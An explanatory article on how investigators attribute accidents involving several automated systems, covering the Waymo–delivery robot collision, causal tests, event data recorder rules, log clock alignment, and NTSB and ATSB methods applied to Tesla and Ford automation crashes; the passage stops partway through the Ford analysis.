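# Forensic attribution of accidents involving several automated decision systems

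## What does it mean to attribute an accident to one of several automated systems?

Forensic attribution means establishing what caused an accident and how firmly the evidence supports that answer. Engineers, safety boards, regulators and courts have long done this for bridges, boilers and aircraft. An automated decision system is software that chooses or triggers actions without a person approving each one. A single car may contain one program that steers, another that brakes in an emergency, and a third that checks whether the driver is watching the road. Financial markets and cloud computing services contain many more, and so do teams of AI programs that pass work to one another. When an accident involves several of these systems, the task changes, because investigators have to decide which of them caused it, how much each contributed, and how sure anyone can be.

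Most of the difficulties already appear in a very small accident between two machines on a Los Angeles street.

### A robotaxi and a delivery robot

On the evening of 27 December 2024, a driverless taxi operated by Waymo hit a sidewalk delivery robot operated by Serve Robotics at an intersection in West Hollywood. No one reported an injury. *Unusual accident in Los Angeles*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN based on a TechCrunch article, describes a video of the collision that spread on social media. The robot crosses the street, reaches the curb, backs up a little to straighten itself and sets off again towards the ramp. The Waymo, turning right, then hits it. The person who posted the video said that the robot had run a red light, but UNN noted that the footage does not show this. *Robot versus robot*, a local television item from FOX 10 Phoenix that is apparently about the same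 video, blames the taxi instead, saying that the robot was crossing "just fine in a crosswalk" when the taxi ran into it.

Waymo's spokesperson told reporters that the robot had stopped at the curb before entering the turning lane, just as the taxi came into the intersection, and that the taxi had braked hard. Waymo also filed a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. A copy appears on a crash-tracking site as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The public version omits the day and the street names, but the month, city, right turn and impact speed match this collision. According to the report, the taxi had a green light and the robot faced a steady red hand. The robot stopped in the leftmost lane of the street it was crossing, the taxi began its turn into the rightmost lane, and the robot started moving again. The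 front of the taxi touched the robot at 4 mph.

There is less evidence about Serve's side. *Self-Driving Waymo Cab Smashes Into Delivery Robot* (2025), Best of AI's short digest of a Futurism article, includes Serve's confirmation that a person was supervising the robot remotely. According to the digest, Waymo's software had identified the robot as an inanimate object, and this contributed to the collision. The digest is poor evidence for this claim because it summarizes a second-hand report. If the claim is true, it is important because Waymo told reporters that its cars take more care around children and pedestrians, so the category the software gave the robot could have changed how the taxi drove.

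It is unclear whether the robot crossed on red. Waymo and the person who posted the video both say it did, but no independent public record confirms this. The signal's timing log or the robot's own camera might settle the point. The accounts also differ on whether the robot paused in the far lane or at the curb, though these may have been two separate pauses. UNN reported no damage, while Waymo told NHTSA that both machines had some. It is also unclear what the remote supervisor was doing. If the supervisor told the robot to start moving again, a human made one of the two decisive choices that night.

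### Four questions that sound like one

Someone who asks which robot was responsible may want to know any of four things.

One question is what caused the event. Investigators usually start with the but-for test, in which they imagine one factor changed, keep everything else as it was, and ask whether the outcome would have been avoided. If the robot had stayed where it was for a few more seconds, the taxi would probably have finished its turn. If the taxi had waited until the robot was on the sidewalk, there would also have been no contact. Both decisions pass the test, so both count as causes in the everyday sense, though harder cases need a more formal definition. The test works only with a specific alternative. "If the taxi had behaved differently" is too vague, because waiting, turning wider and braking earlier might lead to different results.

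The but-for test does not measure causal contribution, which is the part that a system's action or inaction played in bringing about one particular outcome. Both systems pass the test, but that does not mean each contributed half. Someone might argue that the robot contributed more, because it set off again after appearing to wait. Someone else might argue that the taxi did, because it was heavier and struck the blow. The first person is measuring how unexpected an action was, the second how much force it supplied, and nothing in the video shows which measure to use.

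Fault depends on duties, so the red hand matters greatly here. A robot that ignored it broke a rule and a robot that had the walk signal did not, even though the physical sequence in the last two seconds could be identical in both cases. A system that causes a crash may have breached no duty, and some breaches make no difference to the crash. Platform Aeronaut warns beside Waymo's report that involvement in a crash does not establish responsibility or fault. Courts divide liability under separate legal rules.

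Finally, someone may want to know how to prevent another such collision. The best remedy may have little to do with the system that contributed most. Serve could program its robots to line up with the ramp on the first attempt, Waymo could have its cars wait for anything in a crosswalk that has moved in the last few seconds, and the city could rebuild the curb. A radio link between the two machines might also have prevented the collision, but few people would say that the lack of one caused it.

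### This accident and accidents of its kind

An actual cause is something that caused a particular event, while a general tendency makes events of that kind more likely. People often treat evidence of a general tendency as if it were evidence of an actual cause.

TribLive reported that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles in 2025 because a software defect had led to a series of minor crashes. It is reasonable to suspect such a defect in any crash involving an affected car. To show that it caused a particular crash, an investigator still has to find that the defect affected how the car drove in that crash and that the car would otherwise have stopped or steered clear.

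Crash statistics have the same limit, and American ones have others. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the rule under which Waymo filed its report, against treating the data as statistically representative. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that depends on customers' complaints, and companies do not have to disclose how many miles their vehicles drive. Better data would remove those distortions but still would not show whether a system failed in a particular accident. A system with ten times the error rate of another may have worked perfectly in that accident. Conversely, backing up to line up with a ramp is presumably harmless nearly every time a robot does it, but it may still contribute to an accident.

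Classification schemes can blur the distinction as well. *Incident 881*, the entry for the Los Angeles collision in the public AI Incident Database, lists both companies' systems as allegedly implicated. The database's automatic classifier files the event under "lack of capability or robustness" and gives the responsible entity as "AI". That may help someone count incidents by type, but the label fits both the taxi and the robot, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

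### Five patterns

The but-for test works fairly well for the Los Angeles collision because each machine did one identifiable thing. Accidents involving several systems are often structured so that the test identifies too many causes or none. Five patterns come up repeatedly.

In the first, several backstops all fail to act. A backstop is a system meant to prevent harm when another system or a person fails. For example, a driver falls asleep, the car's attention monitor gives no alarm, and the emergency brake does not engage. If either device alone would have prevented the crash, each failure passes the but-for test, and the investigator has an unranked list of causes. If preventing the crash required both devices, neither failure passes by itself, because the crash would still have happened with only one device working.

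An outcome is overdetermined when two or more factors were each enough to produce it. For example, two trading programs might sell at the same moment, each selling enough on its own to push a share price below the level that forces other investors to sell. The price would still fall that far without either one of the programs, so neither passes the but-for test. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that the forced selling had no cause.

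Preemption is similar, except that one factor produces the outcome before another, which would also have produced it, can take effect. Suppose a cleanup program deletes a customer database one minute before a second program, following its own faulty schedule, would have deleted it. The first program clearly deleted the data. Yet if the question is whether the customers would have had their data the next morning, the first program fails the but-for test, because the second would have deleted the data anyway. The first program passes the test if the question is about the loss at that exact minute, so the result depends heavily on how precisely the investigator describes the outcome.

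Sometimes automated systems disrupt each other even though each behaves as designed. Engineers who examine each system alone find no fault, because the problem lies in the combination. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes a possible example. Two Waymo cars appeared to have touched on a dead-end street, and a third, coming the other way, stopped and completed the blockage. Stopping for an obstruction was the correct behavior for the third car, but the video does not make clear whether the first two were also behaving as their designers intended, so the example fits only partly. The Los Angeles collision may also belong here, because a robot that corrects its approach to a ramp and a car that turns across a stationary object could both have been following sensible rules.

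In the last pattern, one shared fault disables two or more systems together. Fortune (2025) described Waymo cars in San Francisco that halted at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of intersections, after a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. An investigator who counted each stopped car as a separate failure would miss what they had in common. The investigator could still attribute the stops to either the outage or the way Waymo's cars responded to it. Both pass the but-for test, because the lights would have worked without the power cut, and other drivers met the same dark lights and kept moving, swerving around the stationary taxis.

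An accident can combine these. For instance, several backstops may have failed at once because of a shared fault, in which case investigators need to do more than record each failure.

### Why this is not just a chain of human errors

Investigators have long dealt with accidents that have several contributors, such as when a mechanic leaves a bolt loose, an inspector overlooks it, and a pilot misreads the warning. They reconstruct what happened by examining wreckage and interviewing people, who can usually give some account of what they saw and meant to do. Software can be easier to investigate in some ways, because it may keep exact records and engineers may be able to run it again on the same inputs. But four things make the work harder.

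The systems often come from different companies. Waymo's engineers presumably do not know the rules a Serve robot uses to decide when to start moving, and Serve's engineers do not know how Waymo's software predicts that movement. What the taxi would have done if the robot had waited depends on both companies' software.

The systems also make decisions in fractions of a second. Suppose, for illustration, that the taxi was turning at 10 mph when it began to brake, and that it slowed at 7 meters per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road. At contact it was still moving at 4 mph and needed about another 23 centimeters to stop. Braking a twentieth of a second earlier would have given it that distance, if the robot's position is treated as fixed. The clocks in two machines from different companies can easily differ by more than that. An investigator who combined the two logs without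 correcting for the difference might get the order of events wrong, and so misjudge which machine reacted to the other.

Software may also change after an accident. A company that finds a defect will want to correct it quickly across its whole fleet, and it should. But a test on an updated car shows how the new version behaves, so investigators need the version that was running during the accident, along with its settings. Outsiders may not learn which version that was, because NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for that field of a crash report.

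The hardest problem is probably that interested parties hold the logs. According to a 2026 letter from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), NHTSA's order is the only national requirement in the United States to report crashes of vehicles with driving automation. Companies write these reports themselves. NHTSA explains that a company must file even if it has not verified the information, need not seek further details afterwards, and may ask the agency to keep the narrative confidential. Since June 2025, when a crash involves more than one reporting company, generally only one has to report it, unless the others have different information. The national record of a collision between two companies' vehicles may therefore contain only one company's account.

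Parties with a stake in the outcome also choose what to compare an accident with. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody in it struck a 9-year-old who was crossing midblock in a Santa Monica school zone. In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Waymo said its model showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, and it presented the car's lower speed as a safety benefit. This counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different, may be correct. But because it replaces the car with a human driver, it doesn't show whether the same car would have missed the child if it had approached more slowly. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, is conducting its own inquiry, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) marks its findings so far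 as preliminary. To test either comparison, investigators would need to know how fast the car was going, when its sensors first detected the child and when it began to brake. Waymo probably has the most detailed record of these facts.

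## What do event data recorders and system logs capture?

Nearly every new car in the United States has an event data recorder (EDR), a function that stores data such as speed and braking for the seconds around a crash. It usually shares a housing with the computer that fires the airbags. Investigators can buy the equipment to read it, so it is often the only record they can open without the manufacturer's help. But regulators wrote its requirements in 2006, largely to collect data on impacts and airbags, and the requirements don't include storing anything about the software that was driving.

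### What triggers an EDR and what it stores

While the car is running, the EDR keeps overwriting a short stretch of data in temporary memory, and it saves that data only if it detects a crash. Under the US rule, 49 CFR Part 563, a recording is triggered when an airbag or similar single-use restraint fires, or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023) gives the rule's text before the latest changes. Braking alone does not trigger the recorder, because that speed change requires an average deceleration of about 15 meters per second squared, roughly one and a half times what hard braking achieves on a dry road.

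The threshold excludes some relevant accidents. The Waymo taxi in West Hollywood touched the delivery robot at 4 mph, or about 6 km/h, so its change in speed would have been below the threshold even if the impact had stopped it completely. A car that hits a pedestrian also loses very little speed from the impact, because the car is much heavier. Unless a restraint deploys, the rule requires no record of such events, and investigators depend on whatever the company logged.

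Once triggered, the EDR copies its data into permanent memory, using stored charge if the crash has cut battery power. It must lock the record if an airbag fired, but later events may overwrite other records.

The rule requires recorders to capture fifteen items. Three cover the period before the crash: the car's speed, how far the driver was pressing the accelerator, and whether the brake pedal was down. Most of the others concern the impact, including the change in speed, whether the driver's seat belt was buckled, and when the front airbags deployed. Manufacturers may also record steering, anti-lock braking and other items, but must record them in the standard format. The rule's definition of EDR data excludes sound and video.

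When software is driving, these definitions make it hard to tell what braked or steered the car. The brake entry refers to the driver's pedal, so if an emergency braking system slows the car without moving the pedal, the record may show the speed falling while the brake is "off". An investigator might suspect that software was braking, but could not tell from these entries whether it was the emergency system or the cruise control. The optional steering entry gives the angle of the steering wheel, which is the same whether the driver or a motor turned it. The rule covers airbag decisions better, requiring an EDR to store the time of the command to fire each front airbag, accurate to two milliseconds.

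Manufacturers must ensure that a tool for reading the data is on the market within 90 days of a vehicle's first sale. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) explains that under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and that anyone else needs their permission or a legal exception to read them. One exception covers safety research that keeps the owner's identity private.

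### The change from 5 seconds to 20

Part 563 originally required 5 seconds of pre-crash data at two samples a second. Congress told NHTSA to find out how much time investigators needed, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) summarizes the study that the agency commissioned from Virginia Tech. Five-second records missed the moment the driver began to steer in 88% of road departures, 80% of rear-end collisions and 64% of crashes at intersections. Using recordings of everyday driving, the researchers estimated that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions before a crash in about 90% of cases.

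In December 2024 NHTSA extended the pre-crash recording requirement for event data recorders (EDRs) to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. An EDR will store 201 values for each affected item, up from 11. A car going 72 mph covers about 32 meters a second, so the distance between samples falls from 16 meters to about 3.

Most cars on the road will not have the longer record for years. NHTSA first set a deadline of 1 September 2027, but manufacturers petitioned for more time, and in May 2026 the agency replaced the deadline with a phase-in:

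| Vehicles built from | Share of a manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles that must comply |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2028 | 25% |
| 1 September 2029 | 50% |
| 1 September 2030 | 75% |
| 1 September 2031 | 100% |

Small manufacturers have until September 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until September 2033.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay, arguing that the upgrade needed only minor software changes and a little more memory. NHTSA estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle. Manufacturers replied that some models would need larger memory chips and power reserves, and that redesigning them midway through production would be expensive. They also warned that they might have to switch off some EDRs until they could comply. Part 563 would allow this, because it regulates only the EDRs that manufacturers choose to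 install and does not require them to install any. NHTSA estimated that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 had one.

The longer record should help investigators see whether a driver ran a stop sign or pressed the wrong pedal. It will not show whether automation was on, because neither the old rule nor the new one requires recorders to log this. Many commenters on the 2024 amendment said that data about driver assistance and automation would be more useful than longer recordings. NHTSA agreed that such data might help, but said that Congress had asked only about recording time and that it might deal with automation later. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that the government put a first step towards a rule on such data on its agenda in fall 2024, and that NHTSA dropped it in 2025.

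Some manufacturers record much more than they have to. General Motors told NHTSA that it based its memory estimate for its latest recorder on 46 pre-crash items. This voluntary data can be very valuable, but an investigator with two cars from different companies may find that only one of them stored the data they need.

### Williston and Mountain View

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, drove at 74 mph into the side of a semitrailer that was turning across the highway. The Tesla's driver died. He had been using Autopilot, a group of Tesla functions that control speed and keep the car in its lane while the driver is supposed to watch the road.

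NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes a crash between a truck and a Tesla that had no EDR but had a control unit that logged far more than an EDR would have. Tesla gave investigators data on 53 variables covering the 42 hours before the crash. The data showed that the driver last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before impact, when he raised the cruising speed. During 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The automatic emergency brake was on but did not activate, and nothing in the log indicated that the software had identified the truck.

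No commercial tool could read this log, so investigators relied on Tesla and its proprietary software to retrieve and interpret the data. NTSB concluded that nobody could verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement, though Tesla may have decoded everything correctly.

A standard event data recorder (EDR) would have been easier to read but much less informative. The NTSB found that the fifteen data items an EDR records could not even show whether the driver or the software was in control when an automated vehicle crashed. In the Williston crash, they would presumably have shown a steady speed and no pressure on either pedal. A car on ordinary cruise control, with an inattentive driver holding the wheel, could have left the same record.

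The truck provided less evidence. Its engine computer could store some driving data, but someone moved the truck the day after the crash, which made some of that data unavailable. The NTSB learned of the circumstances only after NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 28 June, and the truck was back in service by the time the NTSB began its own investigation.

On 23 March 2018, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered towards a hazard, rather than failing to respond to one as the automation at Williston had. The car left its lane, entered the paved triangle between the highway and an exit ramp, and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* formally states that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the triangle because of the system's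 limitations, and the driver's failure to respond, probably because he was distracted by a phone game and relied too much on Autopilot.

Data downloaded from the Tesla indicated that its steering function was in use. An EDR with the optional steering entry could have shown the wheel turning left, but not whether Autopilot was steering or the driver was drifting out of the lane. These two causes would require different remedies.

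### The recommendations of 2017

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. After Williston it made three recommendations about data:

- H-17-37 asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand automated control systems in a crash. The data had to show who or what was in control, and how often and for how long each acted.
- H-17-39 asked NHTSA to use those definitions as a benchmark for new vehicles, and to have the data readily available to federal investigators.
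- H-17-40 asked NHTSA to set a standard reporting format, and to make manufacturers report crashes, incidents and miles driven with these systems on.

In 2020 the NTSB classified all three recommendations as "Open—Unacceptable Response" because neither agency had taken suitable action. NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order met part of H-17-40. On 31 March 2026, after investigating two fatal crashes of Ford cars whose automation records had gaps, the board changed all three to "Closed—Unacceptable Action/Superseded". This means the agencies had not done what the board asked, and the board has replaced the old recommendations with new ones.

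The main replacement is H-26-3, which NTSB (2026) sent to NHTSA in a letter of 14 April. NTSB asked the agency to amend Part 563 so that new cars with partial automation record whether the system was available, whether it was engaged or rejected an attempt to engage it, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults in it or related safety systems. The revised EDR rule that NHTSA published five weeks later contains none of these items. However, the agency had proposed that rule the previous November and limited it to the timetable.

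The data specified in H-26-3 would settle the most basic question, whether automation was on. Its minimum list omits the control actions that H-17-37 covered, so a car could comply without storing how hard the software tried to brake. The list also omits what the software detected.

### Other kinds of recorder

According to the NTSB, the European Union already requires more of EDRs, which must record the state of safety and accident-avoidance systems such as emergency braking and automatic lane steering. The requirement has applied to new models of passenger vehicle since July 2022 and to all new passenger vehicles since July 2024. It does not mention partial automation by name, but the board expects this data to show when it was in use.

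Engineers have also designed a separate recorder for more advanced automation, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). While an EDR stores a series of measurements around an impact, a DSSAD stores time-stamped flags that show whether a human or the system was driving. The standard that NHTSA describes, IEEE 1616.1, covers automation Levels 3 to 5, at which the system does all of the driving under at least some conditions. It does not cover Level 2, partial automation that needs a driver to watch the road. Autopilot in the Williston crash and Ford's system were both Level 2, so the crashes that led to the NTSB's recommendations fall outside the standard.

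A vehicle-technology group within IEEE, a professional body for engineers, asked NHTSA to adopt the standard. The agency declined in May 2026, saying this would need a separate rulemaking. NHTSA is helping to develop a global UN regulation on automated driving that may include DSSAD requirements. If the United States votes for such requirements, NHTSA must begin a process to consider them but does not have to adopt them.

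Aircraft recorders are better than EDRs at preserving the period before an accident. A cockpit voice recorder runs continuously and doesn't need an impact to trigger it. Many keep only the last two hours, so if a plane keeps flying after an incident, the recorder can overwrite the evidence. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum to 25 hours for newly built aircraft, beginning with larger airliners made from May 2025. That is 4,500 times as long as the new EDR record, though it consists of sound rather than measurements.

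Cockpit voice recordings help investigators because pilots tell each other what they have noticed and what they intend to do. Software leaves no similar record unless its designers choose to log the steps between sensor input and the vehicle's actions.

### The five links of a complete log

A complete log would trace each action from input through interpretation, decision and command to execution. The table uses an emergency braking system as an example.

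| Link | What a complete log would store | What Part 563 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Camera images, radar readings and messages from other systems | Nothing |
| Interpretation | What the software took the object to be, where it was and how certain the software was | Nothing |
| Decision | Whether to brake, warn the driver or carry on | Nothing |
| Command | How much braking the software requested, and when | The driver's pedals and the airbag firing times |
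| Execution | What the brakes did and how the car slowed | The car's speed and its change during the impact |

If a car hits a stationary truck without slowing, an outside observer can't tell which of five possible faults was responsible. Glare might have blinded the camera. The software might have detected the truck but classified it as a bridge, or classified it correctly but predicted that the car would pass safely. A network fault might have lost the command to brake, or the brakes themselves might have failed.

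The Williston log covered some of the links. It showed no braking, no warning and no sign that the software had identified the truck, which points to a failure at interpretation or earlier. The images that investigators recovered from the camera were unrelated to the crash, so they could not show whether the camera had a usable view of the trailer.

When an accident involves several systems, each one needs its own chain of records, because the output of one is often the input of another. If a sensor module reports an obstacle and the braking module does nothing, the sensor module's log can show that it sent the message, but only the braking module's log can show whether the message arrived in time and in a form its software could use. Both logs should also identify the software version and settings.

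### Why clocks matter

Investigators can put events from two logs in order only if they know how the logs' clocks compare. Suppose a car is traveling at 72 mph, and one module warns the driver while another controls the brakes. The warning log puts the alert at 10.0 seconds, and the braking log puts the command to brake at 10.3 seconds. The alert seems to have come first, about 10 meters of travel before the command.

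Now suppose that the braking module's clock is half a second fast. On the warning module's clock, the braking module sent the command to brake at 9.8 seconds, about 6 meters before the alert. This could change the attribution. If the alert had come first, as the uncorrected logs indicate, the warning module must have detected the danger without any cue from the braking. Since the braking actually came first, the warning module might just have been programmed to sound an alert whenever the brakes came on.

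The true gap between two events logged by different systems is the logged gap minus the difference between the systems' clocks. Suppose the logs place an alert 0.3 seconds before a command, and investigators know only that the two clocks agreed to within half a second. The alert could then have come anywhere from 0.8 seconds before the command to 0.2 seconds after it. Investigators can be sure of the order only when the logged gap is longer than half a second.

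Clocks also drift. One that gains 50 microseconds every second will be half a second fast in less than three hours. Investigators can correct for a fixed difference between two clocks if both logs recorded the same event, such as a loss of power or the impact itself. To estimate drift as well, they need two shared events, preferably far apart in time.

Timestamps can be misleading even when they all come from a single clock. The Tesla in the Williston crash used GPS time but stamped each value when it reached the control unit, so a delayed measurement would look more recent than it was.

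EDR data are hard to align with other logs because EDRs aren't required to record the date or time of day. They measure time relative to the start of the crash, and the rule allows the timing of pre-crash samples to be off by up to a second. A sample labeled one second before impact may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before impact and the impact itself. The new rule requires more samples but keeps this tolerance, so even a new EDR may not show whether braking came before or after an alert in another log.

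If both logs contain the car's speed, an investigator can sometimes align the two in time by sliding one speed curve along the other until they match. This works well when the car brakes or accelerates sharply. It would have helped little at Williston, where the car did not brake before the impact and apparently stayed close to 74 mph.

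## How do safety boards decide what caused an accident?

A log may show that a car's emergency brake never engaged, but someone still has to decide whether that failure caused the crash. For many serious transport accidents, that is decided by a safety board, a public agency that investigates accidents to prevent more of them. The US board, the NTSB, ends an investigation with a statement of probable cause, which formally explains why the accident happened. It often lists contributing factors too. On 31 March 2026 the NTSB adopted statements on two fatal crashes of Ford cars that were steering and controlling their own speed. Each car had six automated systems that might have affected the outcome, and a driver who was supposed to watch the road.

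### From the first call to the final vote

The NTSB has to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, but it can choose which highway crashes to investigate. Poland and Bruce explain in *NTSB Investigative Process for Crashes Involving Highly Automated Systems* that it picks crashes that have national importance, kill many people, involve new technology or bear on a subject it is already studying. Staff at a 24-hour operations center watch the news for suitable cases. If managers decide to launch an investigation, a team of specialists usually leaves within hours, before physical evidence disappears. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the agency handles about 1,200 aviation cases a year and about 60 in all other kinds of transport combined, so it investigates very few road crashes.

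At the scene, the NTSB names the parties to the investigation. These are organizations with useful technical knowledge, such as the vehicle's manufacturer, the police, a union or a regulator. The NTSB divides the work among groups on subjects such as vehicle performance, recorded data and human behavior. An NTSB specialist chairs each group, and experts from the parties join. The groups meet every evening to compare progress, and NTSB guidance bars journalists, lawyers and the parties' press officers from these meetings (NTSB, 2024).

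The work at the scene takes about a week. Over the following months the groups test equipment, examine undamaged vehicles of the same model, obtain medical records and sometimes run simulations. The board may also hold a public hearing with sworn witnesses. Each group then writes a factual report, which sets out the evidence without drawing conclusions about the cause. In a technical review, every party can read all the drafts and propose changes, but must support any substantive change with technical information. The NTSB posts the finished reports online in a public docket.

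The parties take no part in the analysis that follows. NTSB staff reconstruct the sequence of events, rule out factors that made no difference and look for safety problems. For the Ford crashes, they ruled out the weather, the road, the cars' mechanical condition and the Ford drivers' licensing. Parties may submit proposed causes and recommendations, which go into the docket. The NTSB leaves its staff's analytical reports out of the docket because it regards them as staff opinion. Outsiders can therefore check the evidence and the final reasoning but cannot see where the analysts disagreed.

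The final report contains findings, which are individual conclusions, followed by the probable cause and the recommendations. In major cases the NTSB's members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, debate a draft in public. They vote separately on the findings, the cause and the recommendations, and any member may publish a dissent. An office director can approve lesser reports without a meeting. The board aims to finish within 12 to 24 months. Its staff then follow up on the recommendations, sometimes for years, as they did with the recommendations about data made after the Williston crash.

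### Why manufacturers take part

The NTSB had about 400 staff in 2017 to cover aircraft, trains, ships, pipelines and roads. It cannot employ an expert on every car's software, so it relies on manufacturers, which already have them. In the Ford investigations, Ford retrieved and decrypted the driver-monitoring data with a tool that is not on the market. The NTSB acknowledged that without Ford's support, neither its own investigators nor the police could have established whether the automation was on. Manufacturers also benefit because they learn early what may be wrong with their products. In return, they agree to leave public statements about the investigation to the NTSB.

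One objection is that this gives a company influence over an investigation into its own product. The only parties to each of the two investigations were Ford and a police force. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, people in legal or litigation positions cannot take part, and an NTSB presentation also excludes plaintiffs and insurers. The families of the dead therefore had no equivalent role. A manufacturer does not join the analysis, but it can affect the material analysts use because it decodes the data and explains what the software was meant to do.

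The NTSB could check some of what Ford told it. The module in the San Antonio car that should have stored the most useful data recorded nothing about the crash, and Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power might have been the cause. Police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, which indicated that the car still had power. The NTSB reported Ford's suggestion and the video evidence, but did not explain why the module failed.

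The NTSB had less evidence about emergency braking. Ford said it would not expect the current generation of radar and camera systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. The NTSB did not test this. It reviewed the tests that safety organizations were using when Ford built the cars, and none of them involved approaching a stationary vehicle at more than about 50 mph. The NTSB concluded that the crashes were likely outside the systems' capabilities. That may well be right, but the tests show only that the safety organizations had not required emergency braking to work at 70 mph.

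The NTSB criticized Ford even though the company took part in the investigation. It named one of Ford's design decisions as a contributing factor in the Philadelphia accident and sent the company two recommendations. It is harder to tell whether the party system softens criticism, because there is no report written without Ford's help for comparison.

### How boards define a contributing factor

The NTSB ranks causes in words. In June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into a stationary one near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. As Poland and Bruce recount, the probable cause had two parts. Faulty track circuits stopped the automatic train control from detecting the stationary train, so it kept sending speed commands to the train behind, and the transit authority had not made systemwide use of a test that would have found the fault. The NTSB then listed six contributing factors, including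 the authority's lack of a safety culture and weak oversight by three other bodies. The statement gives no percentages, so it does not show how much the faulty circuits mattered relative to the failure to use the test systemwide.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets international aviation's own definitions of causes and contributing factors in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Causes are the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. Contributing factors are those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. A national board may list causes, contributing factors or both, and neither label implies fault. Manufacturers also take part in investigations under Annex 13, usually as advisers to the representative of the country that designed or built the aircraft.

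The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) uses a stricter test. Under ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, a safety factor contributed if, without it, at least one of these statements would probably have been true:

- The accident would not have happened.
- Its harmful consequences would not have happened, or would have been less serious.
- Another contributing factor would not have happened or existed.

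ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* defines "probably" as a likelihood of more than 66%. The ATSB therefore applies the but-for test with a required level of confidence, and that level can determine what counts as a contributing factor when there are several backstops. Suppose a louder alert and a better emergency brake would each have had a 50% chance of preventing a crash. Under Annex 13, the lack of either one is a contributing factor, because each would have made the crash less probable. Under the Australian test, neither is a contributing factor, because 50% is below the threshold. Yet if the two chances were independent, a car with both improvements would have had a 75% chance of avoiding the crash.

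The last item on the Australian list lets investigators trace an accident back from an operator's mistake to, for example, the training that made the mistake likely. But uncertainty grows with each step. Suppose there is a 67% chance that better training would have prevented the mistake, and a 67% chance that avoiding the mistake would have prevented the accident. If these are independent, better training had only about a 45% chance of preventing the accident by that route. The poor training would still count as a contributing factor.

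At the inquest into the 2005 crash of a Fairchild Metro 23 aircraft in Queensland, lawyers for Australia's aviation regulator argued that the ATSB's method was unintentionally biased towards organizational influences (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). The coroner disagreed, but questioned the use of the 66% threshold in analyzing human behavior, and thought that factors of high and low relevance should not need the same level of proof. The doubt about human behavior matters for automated systems because some of them prevent harm only by getting a person to react. An engineer can calculate what a brake would have done, but can rarely be 66% sure that a distracted driver would have responded to another warning chime.

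### The two Ford crashes

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E traveling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the center lane. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped.

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45-mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. According to the police, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane and the Elantra's driver had stopped behind it to help. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra both died. The NTSB estimated the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08.

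The NTSB started its investigations late. It learned of the San Antonio crash after 19 days and of the Philadelphia crash after 30, when a police officer asked whether its investigators knew anything about BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. Both cars were in BlueCruise's hands-free mode, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered away.

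| System | What it does | Did BlueCruise need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead | Yes |
| Lane centering | Steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane | Yes |
| Forward collision warning | Shows a message and sounds a chime when it detects a hazard ahead | No, but drivers could not switch it off |
| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes if the driver does not react enough to a hazard | No, and drivers could switch it off |
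| Speed assistance ("Intelligent" cruise control) | Adjusts the cruising speed to the speed limit | No |
| Driver monitoring | Watches the driver's eyes and head, and gives an alert if the driver looks away too long | Yes |

### Why none of the six systems prevented the crashes

Lane centering did what Ford intended in both crashes. It kept each car in the middle of its lane, and there was a stationary vehicle ahead in that lane.

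Cruise control also behaved as designed. Above 65 mph, Ford's system does not slow down for a stationary vehicle even if the sensors detect one, and it treats a vehicle as stationary if the sensors have never registered it moving. Ford designed it this way because radar and cameras can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles, particularly at long range, and a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind it. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph cutoff.

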